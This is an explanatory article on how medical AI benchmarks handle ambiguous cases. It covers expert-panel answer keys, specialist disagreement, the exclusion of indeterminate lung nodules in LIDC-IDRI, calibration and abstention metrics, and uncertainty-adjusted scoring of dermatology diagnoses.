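# Diagnostic uncertainty in medical AI benchmarks: excluding ambiguous cases or testing for appropriate doubt

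## Answer keys, disagreement and doubt

A medical AI benchmark is a fixed set of patient cases or questions, each paired with an answer, that researchers use to test how well a model diagnoses or advises. The cases may be scans, tissue slides, exam questions or messages from patients. A person or a program compares the model's answers with the answer key, and the share that match is the model's accuracy. This measure depends on a reliable key, but some cases have no reliable answer because competent specialists disagree or the case does not contain enough information to settle the matter. A designer can delete these ambiguous cases, which leaves a set with a reliable key, or keep them and test whether the model's doubt fits the evidence. Doubt is measured by the confidence the model states with its answer or by its refusal to answer.

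### Where the key comes from

The reference standard is the procedure that supplies the right answer. The cleanest kind is a single test more trustworthy than the one under study, such as a biopsy of a lump found on a scan. Another is what happened to the patient in the following months. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) point out in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* that no error-free test exists for most conditions. Researchers then have to combine weaker evidence. They can fix a rule in advance, such as counting an infection as present on a certain combination of culture and genetic test results, or ask a panel of experts to weigh everything known about each patient.

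Bertens and colleagues reviewed 81 diagnostic studies that used such panels. Of the 63 that reported the panel's size, 29 had a panel of only two members. When members disagreed, some panels talked until they agreed, some voted, and some called in another expert to decide. Sixty-seven of the 81 papers left out too much about the panel for anyone to repeat the procedure.

Many keys mix these methods. Fainting has no independent reference standard, so *Diagnostic accuracy of evaluation of suspected syncope in the emergency department* used one-year follow-up and a committee. If the treating physician, the research physician and the follow-up all indicated the same diagnosis, the study accepted it. A committee of a cardiologist, a neurologist and an internist decided the remaining cases.

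AI researchers have adopted the same methods. For *Ran Score* (2026), a measure of the quality of AI-written radiology reports, six chest radiologists independently labelled 450 reports, and a label entered the key when at least four of them agreed. For *BenchX* (2026), a benchmark for finding cancer on CT scans, a senior radiologist settled disagreements between readers. A third option is to record doubt in the key. *BV score differentiates viral from bacterial-viral co-infection in adenovirus PCR positive children*, a study of a test for bacterial infection, labelled patients "indeterminate" when the experts reached no majority.

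Voting and adjudication both produce one answer per case, no matter how the experts split. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) object in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* that an image six of ten experts call positive then counts the same as one all ten call positive. The answer key omits the panel distribution, which is the share of experts behind each answer. Discussion can also hide doubt. In *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, three experts diagnosed 11 written cases of suspected neurodegenerative disease, first alone and then together. Average consensus rose from 52% to 94% after discussion, but the experts' average confidence, which had been 85%, did not rise. The sample is small, but the pattern suggests that a unanimous key can come from experts who are no surer than when they disagreed.

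### How often specialists disagree

The best-known figures come from a breast pathology study, *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015), in which 115 practising US pathologists each read 60 slides from a pool of 240. Three internationally recognised experts had already read every slide independently, then met to agree on a reference diagnosis. The pathologists matched the reference in 75.3% of their 6,900 readings. Agreement depended heavily on the diagnosis and was lowest for atypia, a borderline category of abnormal but non-cancerous cells. Agreement among the three experts before they conferred was also modest.

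| Reference diagnosis | Practising pathologists who matched it | Panel's own first readings that matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 80% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% | 97% |
| Invasive carcinoma | 96% | 97% |

The 75% comes from a harder test than everyday practice. Elmore and colleagues deliberately included many difficult slides, and readers saw one slide per patient and could not order further stains or a second opinion. The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides* reports a later analysis in which the researchers reweighted the results to the mix of diagnoses found among women in their fifties. On that mix, the panel would confirm 92.3% of readings. The level of disagreement therefore depends partly on which cases the benchmark designer includes. A reading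 that differs from the panel's is also not necessarily a mistake, since Elmore and colleagues note that there is no evidence that the panel's classifications predict patients' outcomes better than those of the pathologists it was correcting.

Psychiatry has no biopsy to confirm a diagnosis. In *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), two clinicians separately interviewed the same patient, each in their usual way, and applied the draft criteria of the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual. The paper reports their agreement as kappa, the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that two raters achieve: κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected from chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The pooled kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder but 0.28 for major depression,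 one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry. Kappa for major depression ranged from 0.13 to 0.42 at individual adult sites.

The correction for chance matters because, as *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains, two raters can agree by luck as well as by following the same procedure. A second study of depression found much higher agreement than the field trials, even after this correction. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, 60 people went through the same structured interview twice. Both interviews found major depression in 17 of them and neither found it in 37, so the two agreed on 54 of 60, or 90%. Each interview gave the diagnosis to a third of the sample, and two unrelated interviews with those rates would agree about 56% of the time. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.77.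 A fixed interview can therefore identify depression fairly consistently. Agreement is much lower when clinicians ask their own questions of patients with several overlapping disorders, as in the field trials, and real consultations are closer to those conditions.

### Four sources of ambiguity

Some cases are ambiguous because information is missing. For example, a man might tell a chatbot that his chest hurts without giving his age or saying how long the pain has lasted. One physician might suspect a strained muscle and another a heart attack, and both would be reasonable. This uncertainty is called reducible because one more question or test could remove it.

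Other patients have findings near the boundary between two categories. In the breast study, 27 pathologists read one slide whose reference diagnosis was atypia. Of these, 13 agreed, nine called it benign and five called it carcinoma in situ. Tissue changes along a continuum that the categories divide, so pathologists who see the same cells can choose different categories. More slides or stains may help with some of these patients, but the categories will still divide a continuum.

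Experts can also apply different standards to findings that nobody disputes. In an example from the field trials, a patient meets the criteria for PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder. One clinician records all four, while a colleague decides that PTSD accounts for every symptom and records only that, so they agree on PTSD but disagree on depression. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) describes the same thing among experts who classify bone marrow cells, each using a slightly different version of a standard that nobody has fully written down. On this account, 94% accuracy against their labels does not mean the model is right about the patient 94% of the time.

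Finally, uncertainty may be irreducible because medical knowledge does not settle the question. Suppose every pathologist agrees that a woman has low-grade carcinoma in situ. Even after every available test, it can remain unclear whether the lesion would ever have harmed her, and so whether she needs surgery and radiation.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians disagreed more when a conversation lacked information or was unclearly worded than when the medicine itself was unsettled. HealthBench is a large benchmark of health conversations in which physicians judge whether a model's reply meets a stated criterion, and they split on 22.5% of 29,511 such judgments. For a subset, a separate group of physicians had tagged the type of uncertainty in each conversation. In that subset, graders disagreed 28.0% of the time where information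 was missing or the wording unclear, 13.4% where the only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty.

A plausible explanation is that physicians can agree that a question is open and that a good reply admits it. Most judgments had just two graders, and the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so the result does not identify the cause of most disagreements. Still, removing disputed cases to filter out ambiguity may leave medically unsettled cases in place.

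### Why designers remove ambiguous cases

One argument for deleting ambiguous cases is fairness to the model, since a right answer counts as an error if the key is wrong. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), independent radiologists re-read knee X-rays from a public repository and moved five images from "no arthritis" to a grade that counts as arthritis. The model under test had called three of those five positive, which counted as false alarms under the old key. The new panel graded more severely overall, so it may have applied a different standard instead of correcting mistakes, but the effect on the model's score is the same either way. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) notes a related problem in MedQA, a widely used set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Some items lack essential information, so models lose marks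 for failing to reason about facts they were never given.

Ambiguous cases also add noise. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the answer key is uncertain enough, accuracy may not separate an expert from someone who labels at random. If specialists divide evenly on a yes-or-no question and one of them supplies the key, an excellent radiologist and a coin toss will each match it half the time. If 20 cases in a set of 100 are like this, two equally good models whose answers on those 20 are independent will typically score about three points apart by chance, enough to reverse the order of close competitors.

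Lionetti and colleagues show that the worry about rankings is justified, but they keep ambiguous images and weight them by their ratings. In their study of chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, an image with six positive votes out of ten counted as 0.6 positive and 0.4 negative. This changed the order of the models, including at the very top in several tasks. When they resampled the annotations, rankings were also more stable under the proportional measures than under the ordinary ones. This weakens the argument for excluding ambiguous cases because they add noise, at least where designers have kept the individual votes.

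Benchmark designers often have too few expert votes per case to make them worth keeping, because expert time is expensive. The three breast specialists each read all 240 slides alone, then spent four full days in meetings. Lionetti and colleagues put the usual number of annotators in medical datasets at two to five. Three readers can only split 3–0 or 2–1, which gives a crude estimate of how the profession would divide. A designer with a fixed budget may reasonably prefer many clear cases to a few well-documented disputes.

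*Ran Score* left out findings marked uncertain on the grounds that, in the clinic, uncertainty leads to further investigation or follow-up rather than a definitive label. This is a fair description of clinical practice, but it also implies that further investigation is the correct response for these patients, and a benchmark could score a model on whether it gives that response. Excluding uncertain cases also changes the mix of those that remain. Without the 23 knee images that the panel graded as doubtful, 21 of the other 27 are positive.

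### Measuring doubt

Suppose a model reads five chest X-rays, decides whether each patient has pneumonia, and states its confidence in each answer.

| Patient | Stated confidence | Answer | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| B | 90% | wrong | 0.81 |
| C | 60% | right | 0.16 |
| D | 60% | right | 0.16 |
| E | 60% | wrong | 0.36 |

Its accuracy is three out of five, or 60%.

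Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. A model that gave 80% confidence for all five patients and got four right would be perfectly calibrated on them. The model in the table is not perfectly calibrated, because only half of the answers it gave with 90% confidence were right.

Expected calibration error quantifies this. It is the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers, calculated within groups of answers with similar confidence and weighted by group size. For patients A and B the gap is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. For C, D and E it is 0.67 − 0.60, about 0.07. The weighted average is (2 × 0.40 + 3 × 0.07) / 5, or roughly 0.20, where 0 is perfect. Five patients are far too few for a real estimate, and the result also depends on how the groups are drawn. A more basic weakness is that a model can reach zero without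 being useful. If the model had stated 60% for every patient, its calibration error would be zero, but a doctor would not know which two answers to check.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The squared errors in the table add up to 1.50, so the score is 0.30. Patient B accounts for over half the total. Lower scores are better, and a model that always stated 50% confidence would score 0.25, so this model did worse than that even though most of its answers were right. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest reporting earns the best score on average. If the true chance of being right is p and the model states q, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p.

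That guarantee applies to whatever answer the key records, so if the key keeps only the majority answer, even a proper rule can reward certainty about a case that divided the experts. Suppose three of five radiologists see pneumonia. A model that states a 60% probability of pneumonia, matching the panel's split, has a squared error of 0.16, while a model that states 100% has an error of zero.

Abstention is declining to give a diagnosis or recommendation, and coverage is the share of cases that the system answers itself. If the model in the table abstained whenever its confidence fell below 70%, it would answer only A and B. Coverage would drop to 40% and accuracy on the answered cases to 50%, because the model was confident about B, which it got wrong, and unsure about C and D, which it got right. If its low confidence had fallen on B and E instead, it would have answered the other three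 correctly, at 60% coverage. Doubt was more useful for the pathologists in the breast study, who matched the reference on 81% of the readings they rated less difficult and 62% of those they rated more difficult. If they had passed every difficult reading to a colleague, their coverage would have been 70%, and their agreement with the reference on the remaining readings would have risen from 75% to 81%.

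Accuracy ignores stated confidence, so a model that is wrong at 51% confidence loses the same mark as one that is wrong at 99%. Unless the benchmark deducts marks for wrong answers, "I don't know" also scores the same as an error, and a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. This rewards guessing, which is a poor habit when the choices are hard. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models on altered versions of three medical benchmarks. As the number of plausible options grew, the models became worse at finding the correct answer and at abstaining when the options offered were wrong. They were even less cautious when the abstention option was worded "I don't know" instead of "None of the Above".

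## Lung nodules: deleting the cases rated indeterminate

The simplest way to deal with an ambiguous case is to delete it. Researchers who build models to classify lung nodules have done this since at least 2013, and many still do. A nodule is a small, roughly round spot on a chest scan that may be an early cancer or something harmless, such as a scar. Much of the research uses LIDC-IDRI (the Lung Image Database Consortium and Image Database Resource Initiative), a public collection that the US National Cancer Institute launched. It holds 1,018 CT scans from 1,010 patients.

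*An Appraisal of Lung Nodules Automatic Classification Algorithms for CT Images* describes how four experienced radiologists read each scan in two rounds. Each first marked the scan alone, then saw the other three's marks and made a final decision, with no obligation to agree. The collection therefore keeps disagreements that a consensus meeting would have removed. *M3Net* (2026), a paper on a nodule classifier, counts 2,669 nodules of at least 3 mm in the collection. Only 928 of them have marks from all four radiologists.

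The radiologists also rated how likely each of these nodules was to be malignant. *Computer-aided detection (CADe) and diagnosis (CADx) system for lung cancer* lists the ratings as highly unlikely (1), moderately unlikely (2), indeterminate (3), moderately suspicious (4) and highly suspicious (5). Of the 1,109 nodules in that study, 323 were indeterminate. According to *Faithful learning with sure data for lung nodule diagnosis* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the radiologists rated every nodule as if the patient were a 60-year-old male smoker. The ratings describe how a nodule looks, and most patients have no diagnosis to check them against. The Cancer Imaging Archive, which distributes the scans, has diagnoses from biopsy, surgery or two years of stable images for only a limited set of patients (157, according to Zhang and colleagues).

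### Dropping the middle rating

Most nodule classifiers answer either benign or malignant. To produce a matching answer key, researchers usually take the mean or median of the radiologists' ratings, label nodules below 3 benign and those above 3 malignant, and drop those at exactly 3. In an early example, Han, Zhang and colleagues used only the 905 nodules with "certain" ratings (*A texture feature analysis for diagnosis of pulmonary nodules using LIDC-IDRI database*).

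Later papers did the same on a larger scale. *Lung and Pancreatic Tumor Characterization in the Deep Learning Era* (2018) began with 1,340 nodules and dropped the 196 (15%) with a mean rating of 3 to account for "malignancy indecision among radiologists". *Diagnose Like a Radiologist* (2022) dropped 612 of 2,557 (24%) to reduce uncertainty in the labels, and noted that previous studies had done so. *3D-Morphomics, Morphological Features on CT scans for lung nodule malignancy diagnosis* (2022) excluded nodules with a median rating of 3 because nobody can assign them to either class.

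Studies use different rules for dropping nodules. Suppose four radiologists rate a nodule 2, 3, 3 and 5. Its median is 3, so a study that uses medians drops it. Its mean is 3.25, so a study that drops only nodules with a mean of exactly 3 keeps it and labels it malignant. Other studies drop every nodule with a mean between 2.5 and 3.5, including this one. Studies also differ on how many radiologists must have marked a nodule. *Relationship between pulmonary nodule malignancy and surrounding pleurae, airways and vessels* (2021) lists seven studies that extracted between 891 and 2,669 nodules from the same collection. Two accuracy figures reported on LIDC-IDRI may therefore come from quite different sets of nodules.

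An average of 3 is also ambiguous. Four radiologists may all have chosen 3, or two may have chosen 1 and two 5. To separate these cases, Zhang and colleagues first discarded nodules with widely spread ratings. Of the 686 that remained, 338 still had an average of 3, apparently after rounding. The radiologists mostly agreed that these nodules, nearly half the set, were indeterminate.

### How accuracy changes

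Zhang and colleagues trained and tested the same type of model with the 338 nodules either dropped, counted as malignant, or counted as benign. In the table, sensitivity is the share of malignant nodules that the model called malignant, and specificity is the share of benign nodules that it called benign. AUC is the chance that the model gives a random malignant nodule a higher score than a random benign one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The baseline is the accuracy of a program that always gives the more common answer.

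| Nodules averaging 3 | Accuracy | Baseline | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 82.2% | 54.3% | 76.2% | 87.2% | 90.5% |
| Counted as malignant | 80.2% | 72.4% | 90.6% | 52.9% | 81.0% |
| Counted as benign | 86.9% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 95.4% | 87.5% |

Accuracy was highest when the doubtful nodules counted as benign, mostly because the 338 extra benign nodules made "benign" the right answer more often. With these labels, a program that always answers "benign" is right 76.8% of the time. The model beat it by only 10 points, compared with 28 points when the doubtful nodules were deleted, and missed more than 40% of the malignant nodules. AUC, which does not depend on the mix of classes in this way, was highest with the doubtful nodules deleted. Because Zhang and colleagues retrained the model each time, the differences reflect changes in both the training data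 and the test.

*Meta Ordinal Regression Forest for Medical Image Classification with Ordinal Labels* (Lei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) instead kept nodules with a mean rating between 2.5 and 3.5 as a third class, "unsure". ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, scored 85.5% on benign and malignant nodules alone and 54.2% with the third class included. The best method in the paper fell from 88.6% to 63.4%. Those drops overstate the effect of ambiguity, since choosing among three answers is harder than choosing between two. ResNet-18 correctly classified only 29% of the unsure nodules, although its training had included examples of them, and classified the other 71% as benign or malignant.

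### What a trimmed benchmark cannot detect

A made-up example shows how deleting ambiguous cases affects calibration. Suppose 100 patients have lung nodules, and biopsies later show whether each nodule is cancerous. A model gets 95% of the 80 unambiguous scans right and 55% of the 20 ambiguous ones, and it states 95% confidence every time.

| Patients | Number | Correct answers | Stated confidence | Overconfidence |
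|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80 | 76 (95%) | 95% | 0 points |
| Ambiguous | 20 | 11 (55%) | 95% | 40 points |
| All | 100 | 87 (87%) | 95% | 8 points |

On a benchmark without the ambiguous patients, the model has 95% accuracy and perfect average calibration. On the full set, its accuracy is 87% and its average confidence is 8 points too high. The error is concentrated in the ambiguous fifth of patients, for whom the model is 95% confident but only 55% accurate. This 40-point gap is visible only with stratified reporting, which gives separate results for clear and ambiguous patients. The benchmark overstates accuracy more when a larger share of patients is deleted. If 49% of the patients were ambiguous, as in the set that Zhang and colleagues used, accuracy on all patients would be about 75%, but accuracy on the trimmed benchmark would still be 95%.

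Suppose a second model gives exactly the same answers but states 55% confidence for the ambiguous patients. The two models get identical results on the trimmed benchmark, but the second is much more useful in a clinic. If the clinic referred every patient below 90% confidence to a radiologist, the second model would answer only the 80 clear cases, with 95% accuracy. With the first model, the clinic would refer nobody. On the full set, the second model has the better Brier score, at 0.09 compared with 0.12 for the first.

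This limitation is especially awkward for research on doubt. Tripodi, De Rosis and Rezaeiravesh (2026), in *Uncertainty-driven training for three-dimensional calibrated lung nodule classification*, tried to improve the calibration of nodule classifiers and measured how the error rate changed when the classifiers abstained on their most uncertain predictions. They first excluded LIDC-IDRI nodules with a mean rating between 2.5 and 3.5 "to reduce label noise", which left 809. One of their training methods cut ResNet-18's calibration error from 0.09 to 0.04. This estimate is rough because the test set was about 15% of the nodules, or some 120, and it comes from nodules that radiologists found relatively easy to classify.

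Tripodi and colleagues also checked whether the models were more uncertain when they were wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best training method averaged 0.696 on LIDC-IDRI, just short of the 0.70 they treat as practically useful. The models' uncertainty was therefore a fairly weak predictor of their errors, even with the indeterminate nodules excluded. How well it would predict errors on those nodules has not been tested.

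### Current practice

Other recent papers still drop the indeterminate nodules, some with reservations. *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025) removed those with a median rating of 3 from one of its training sets because they "could not be reliably classified as benign or malignant". It handled confirmed diagnoses separately, and found 77 tissue-confirmed cancers and 36 non-cancers in the collection. *NodMAISI* (2025) used an established subset of 677 nodules labelled by radiologists' suspicion, and acknowledged that researchers widely use these labels for benchmarking although no tissue diagnosis supports them.

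Narayanan (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Task Morphological Concept Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Assessment*, excluded every rating of 3 (indeterminate) but warned that this should not be read as an improvement in clinical reliability, because indeterminate cases matter in practice. The study treated each radiologist's rating as a separate example, and 3,918 remained after the exclusion. If one radiologist rated a nodule 3 and another rated it 4, the nodule therefore stays in the data, labelled as higher risk, with no record of the first radiologist's doubt.

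Some researchers have kept the indeterminate nodules. *AutoRad-Lung* (2025) classified nodules as benign, malignant or unsure, and *M3Net* did not exclude nodules for having indeterminate scores. *M3Net* also used a second collection of 224 nodules, most of them diagnosed from tissue.

### The older rule for unclear test results

Researchers who study blood tests and other conventional diagnostics have also long been tempted to leave out difficult patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its nonbinding *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), uses the term spectrum bias for the error that arises when a study omits part of the range of patients who would receive the test in practice. Its example is studies that include very healthy people and people with severe disease but leave out the harder cases in between, which makes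 a test look better than it will be in use. Dropping nodules rated 3 closely fits this description, because it keeps the two ends of the scale and removes the middle. The FDA also recommends that researchers report how many subjects they planned to test, tested, analysed and omitted.

A related problem arises when the test gives an unclear result. Suppose a test is positive for 70 of 100 people with a disease, negative for 10 and indeterminate for 20. Among 100 people without the disease, it is negative for 70, positive for 10 and indeterminate for 20.

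| Indeterminate results | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 70/80 = 87.5% | 70/80 = 87.5% |
| Counted as negative | 70/100 = 70% | 90/100 = 90% |
| Counted as positive | 90/100 = 90% | 70/100 = 70% |

Counting the unclear results as positive raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, and counting them as negative does the opposite. Deleting them makes the test appear to do well on both, but no doctor could obtain those results on all 200 people. The FDA advises against discarding unclear results and suggests reporting performance twice, once with them counted as positive and once as negative. Shinkins (2013) warns that leaving out inconclusive results can mislead readers about a test's accuracy and usefulness, and notes that research on test accuracy often overlooks such results.

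The rule on unclear results applies most directly to a model that abstains, since abstention is an unclear result from the test. With LIDC-IDRI, the model gives an answer and the reference standard is unclear. Researchers could still apply the rule's idea by scoring one trained model twice, counting the disputed nodules first as malignant and then as benign. In the example of 100 patients, suppose the 20 ambiguous nodules never had a biopsy and the model called 12 of them malignant. Its accuracy would be 88% if all 20 were malignant and 84% if all were benign. The 20 are probably a mixture, so the true figure could be as low as 76%, if the model were wrong about all of them, or as high as 96%, if it were right about all of them. A benchmark that reported these limits would show how much the accuracy depends on the missing diagnoses.

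The FDA guidance also applies to the nodules that remain. It reserves the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with the best available method of diagnosis. Radiologists' impressions of a scan are probably not the best available method for lung cancer, since biopsy is possible. For weaker comparisons the guidance recommends reporting "agreement", so the 82.2% in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues is the model's agreement with radiologists who were fairly sure.

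### The case for deletion

Designers can reasonably reply that a rating of 3 does not establish whether a nodule is cancer, so without a biopsy, any label they give it could add error to the answer key. *Experimenting with Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2020), which dropped nodules with a median rating of 3, calls the collection's labels weak and says ratings made by eye are not trustworthy, however experienced the radiologist.

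Zhang and colleagues provide some support for this. They took models trained on LIDC-IDRI and tested them on 330 surgically diagnosed nodules from a Shanghai hospital, half of them malignant. A model trained with the 3s counted as malignant scored 50.3%, no better than chance. Leaving the 3s out raised the score to 60.3%, and counting them as benign raised it to 66.4%. The six-point gain from including them as benign is tentative because results varied by four or five points between runs, but it suggests that the middle ratings contain some information and that many of these nodules are benign.

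Dropping indeterminate nodules is easier to defend in training than in testing. *Meta ordinal weighting net for improving lung nodule classification* (2021) calls their omission "a great waste of medical data", but the measured benefit of including them is small. When Lei and colleagues added them to the training set and tested on clear nodules, their own method improved from 88.6% to 88.9%, while ResNet-18 fell from 85.5% to 83.3%. A developer can therefore train on clear nodules without losing much, but this does not justify removing the unclear ones from the test, because patients with such nodules will still come to the clinic.

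Doubts about the radiologists' ratings also apply to the nodules that designers keep. The model trained without the nodules rated 3 agreed with the radiologists' labels 82.2% of the time, but it was 60.3% accurate on the surgical nodules and called 68% of the benign ones malignant. Part of the drop must come from the change of hospital and patients. The benign nodules had also worried doctors enough to operate, so they were probably harder than average. Even so, high agreement with radiologists on clear-looking nodules was a poor guide to accuracy against tissue diagnoses.

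The uncertainty behind a rating of 3 can often be reduced, since a biopsy or a later scan may show whether the nodule is cancer. Without either, a benchmark can still use the nodule to test whether a model expresses appropriate doubt, either by keeping the ratings as vote shares or by accepting "indeterminate on this scan" as the right answer. If four radiologists independently choose 3 and a model reports 95% confidence in cancer, the model's answer implies that the scan shows something they could not see. A designer can flag that answer without knowing the diagnosis, but only the patient's later results can show whether the model was overconfident or had detected a real sign of cancer.

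## Skin photographs: replacing one diagnosis with several plausible ones

A dermatologist who cannot be sure from a photograph can write a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that might explain what it shows. The list records the doubt, so a benchmark designer can keep the kind of case that nodule researchers exclude. Scoring answers is harder, because dermatologists may write different lists for the same photograph.

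Diagnoses lower on a list can matter as much as the top one. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a growth that is probably a harmless mole but might be melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The doctor may take a biopsy simply because melanoma is on the list. If a rash could be eczema or psoriasis, the doctor can prescribe a steroid cream without deciding between them.

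### Merging the lists into one answer

Liu and colleagues built a Google system that recognises 26 common skin conditions from photographs and a medical history. They tested it on 3,756 cases from a service that diagnoses patients remotely, after excluding undiagnosable cases and patients with several skin conditions. Three US board-certified dermatologists reviewed each case and rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5.

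One doctor's 4 may mean the same as another's 3, so the researchers used the ratings only to rank each doctor's own diagnoses. A first-place diagnosis earned one point, a second-place diagnosis half a point and a third-place diagnosis a third of a point. The diagnosis with the most points became the answer key.

The system's first diagnosis matched the key in 71% of cases (its top-1 accuracy), and one of its first three did so in 93% (its top-3 accuracy). On a subset of 963 cases with more of the rarer conditions, its top-1 accuracy was 67%, compared with 63% for dermatologists. The gap was wider for top-3 accuracy, with the system at 90% and dermatologists at 75%.

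Liu and colleagues also checked how much the answer key depended on which dermatologists wrote it. Two panels of three dermatologists agreed on the primary diagnosis in 71% of cases, and two individual dermatologists agreed in 58%. Pooling three opinions made the key more reliable, but a different panel would still have changed the answer in more than a quarter of cases.

Some disagreements were about wording. The answer key labelled 27 cases as allergic contact dermatitis, a rash from touching something the patient is allergic to. Some clinicians wrote only "contact dermatitis", which also covers rashes from irritants, and received no credit. Two other dermatologists later reviewed the 27 cases and found that eight lacked the classic appearance.

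### Sampling many answer keys

Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth*, reanalysed Google's skin data, this time with 419 possible conditions. In one example, six dermatologists reviewed a growth. The usual method made haemangioma, an overgrowth of blood vessels, the right answer, so a model that answered "melanoma" would have scored zero. Yet five of the six dermatologists had listed melanoma, and one of them had listed nothing else.

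Their alternative is to treat the answer key itself as uncertain. For each photograph they assume an unknown set of probabilities, λ, one for each condition. The doctors' lists, b, are evidence about λ. The probability of diagnosis y is then

p(y | b) = ∫ p(y | λ) p(λ | b) dλ.

In words, the method considers every possible set of probabilities and gives more weight to those that fit the doctors' lists.

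The simpler of their two models converts the points into shares, λ̂. It then draws λ from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over proportions that add up to 100%, with parameters γλ̂. γ, called reliability, measures how much to trust the panel and works roughly like the number of doctors on it. When γ is small, the draws vary widely. As γ grows towards infinity, every draw approaches λ̂ and the method returns the usual single key.

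Suppose three dermatologists see a photograph that could show a haemangioma, a melanoma or a mole. Diagnoses that tie for second place split the half point.

| Dermatologist | First choice | Tied for second | Haemangioma | Melanoma | Mole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Haemangioma | Melanoma, mole | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | Haemangioma | Melanoma, mole | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | Melanoma | Haemangioma, mole | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
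| Total points | | | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Share (λ̂) | | | 50% | 33% | 17% |

The conventional answer is haemangioma. With γ set to 6, one draw of λ might give haemangioma 58%, melanoma 30% and the mole 12%, which also makes haemangioma the answer. Another might give them 35%, 50% and 15%, which makes it melanoma. Over many draws, haemangioma ranks first 64% of the time, melanoma 28% and the mole 8%. Stutz and colleagues call the largest of these figures the annotation certainty, which is 64% for this patient.

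Suppose two models each offer two diagnoses, one haemangioma and mole, the other haemangioma and melanoma. Both models are right according to the conventional key. Across the sampled keys, the model that left out melanoma is right 72% of the time, and the one that included it is right 92% of the time.

Averaging this result over all patients gives uncertainty-adjusted accuracy:

UA-accuracy = (1 / NM) Σₙ Σₘ 1[top(λₙₘ) ∈ Cₙ].

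Here N is the number of patients, M is the number of sampled keys, and Cₙ is the model's set of diagnoses for patient n. The term in brackets is 1 if Cₙ contains the most probable diagnosis in the sampled key, and 0 otherwise.

Each round of sampling also produces an answer key for the whole test, and so a separate accuracy figure. In a hypothetical test with 75 clear patients and 25 like the one in the table, a model might get all the clear patients right and answer "haemangioma" for the other 25. It would score 100% on the conventional key but average 91% across the sampled keys, with most scores between 86% and 96%.

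Stutz and colleagues scored four classifiers against 1,000 sampled answer keys. Annotation certainty was well below 100% for at least a quarter of the cases at a medium reliability setting. Scoring against the conventional key usually overestimated top-3 accuracy, sometimes by several percentage points. A classifier's accuracy differed by up to four points between the most and least favourable keys.

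Under a stricter measure, the model's top two or three diagnoses had to be the same as those in the sampled key. Scores were much lower, and the four classifiers ranked in a different order. The classifiers were evidently much better at including the most likely condition than at identifying the next most likely ones. Yet a second or third diagnosis, such as melanoma, can determine whether the patient has a biopsy.

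The researchers also sorted the conditions into low, medium and high risk. This removed some disagreement, because two different diagnoses often carry the same risk. But many patients still had evidence for more than one risk level. Benchmark designers who report accuracy "on high-risk patients" therefore have to decide which patients those are, and the panel may not agree.

Uncertainty-adjusted accuracy scores a model's diagnoses but not its stated confidence. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) extended the sampling idea to calibration by averaging calibration error over 100 sampled sets of labels. One of its tests used ISIC 2019, a public collection of about 25,000 skin images. No public study records how several doctors read each of these images, so the researchers simulated nine dermatologists from a table of how often doctors confuse one condition with another.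 The simulation assigns the same uncertainty to every image with the same consensus label, even if one shows a textbook melanoma and another a blurred one. This version of the test therefore cannot establish whether a model is less confident about the blurred image.

### Choosing how many diagnoses to list

A companion paper, *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2023), addresses how many diagnoses a model should offer. Conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores into a list of diagnoses with a known error rate. The developer takes calibration cases with known answers, looks up the score the classifier gave the right answer in each, and sets a threshold that a chosen share of those scores reach, say 72%. For a new patient, the model lists every diagnosis that scores at or above the threshold. If new patients resemble the calibration cases, at least 72% of the lists will,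 on average, contain the right answer.

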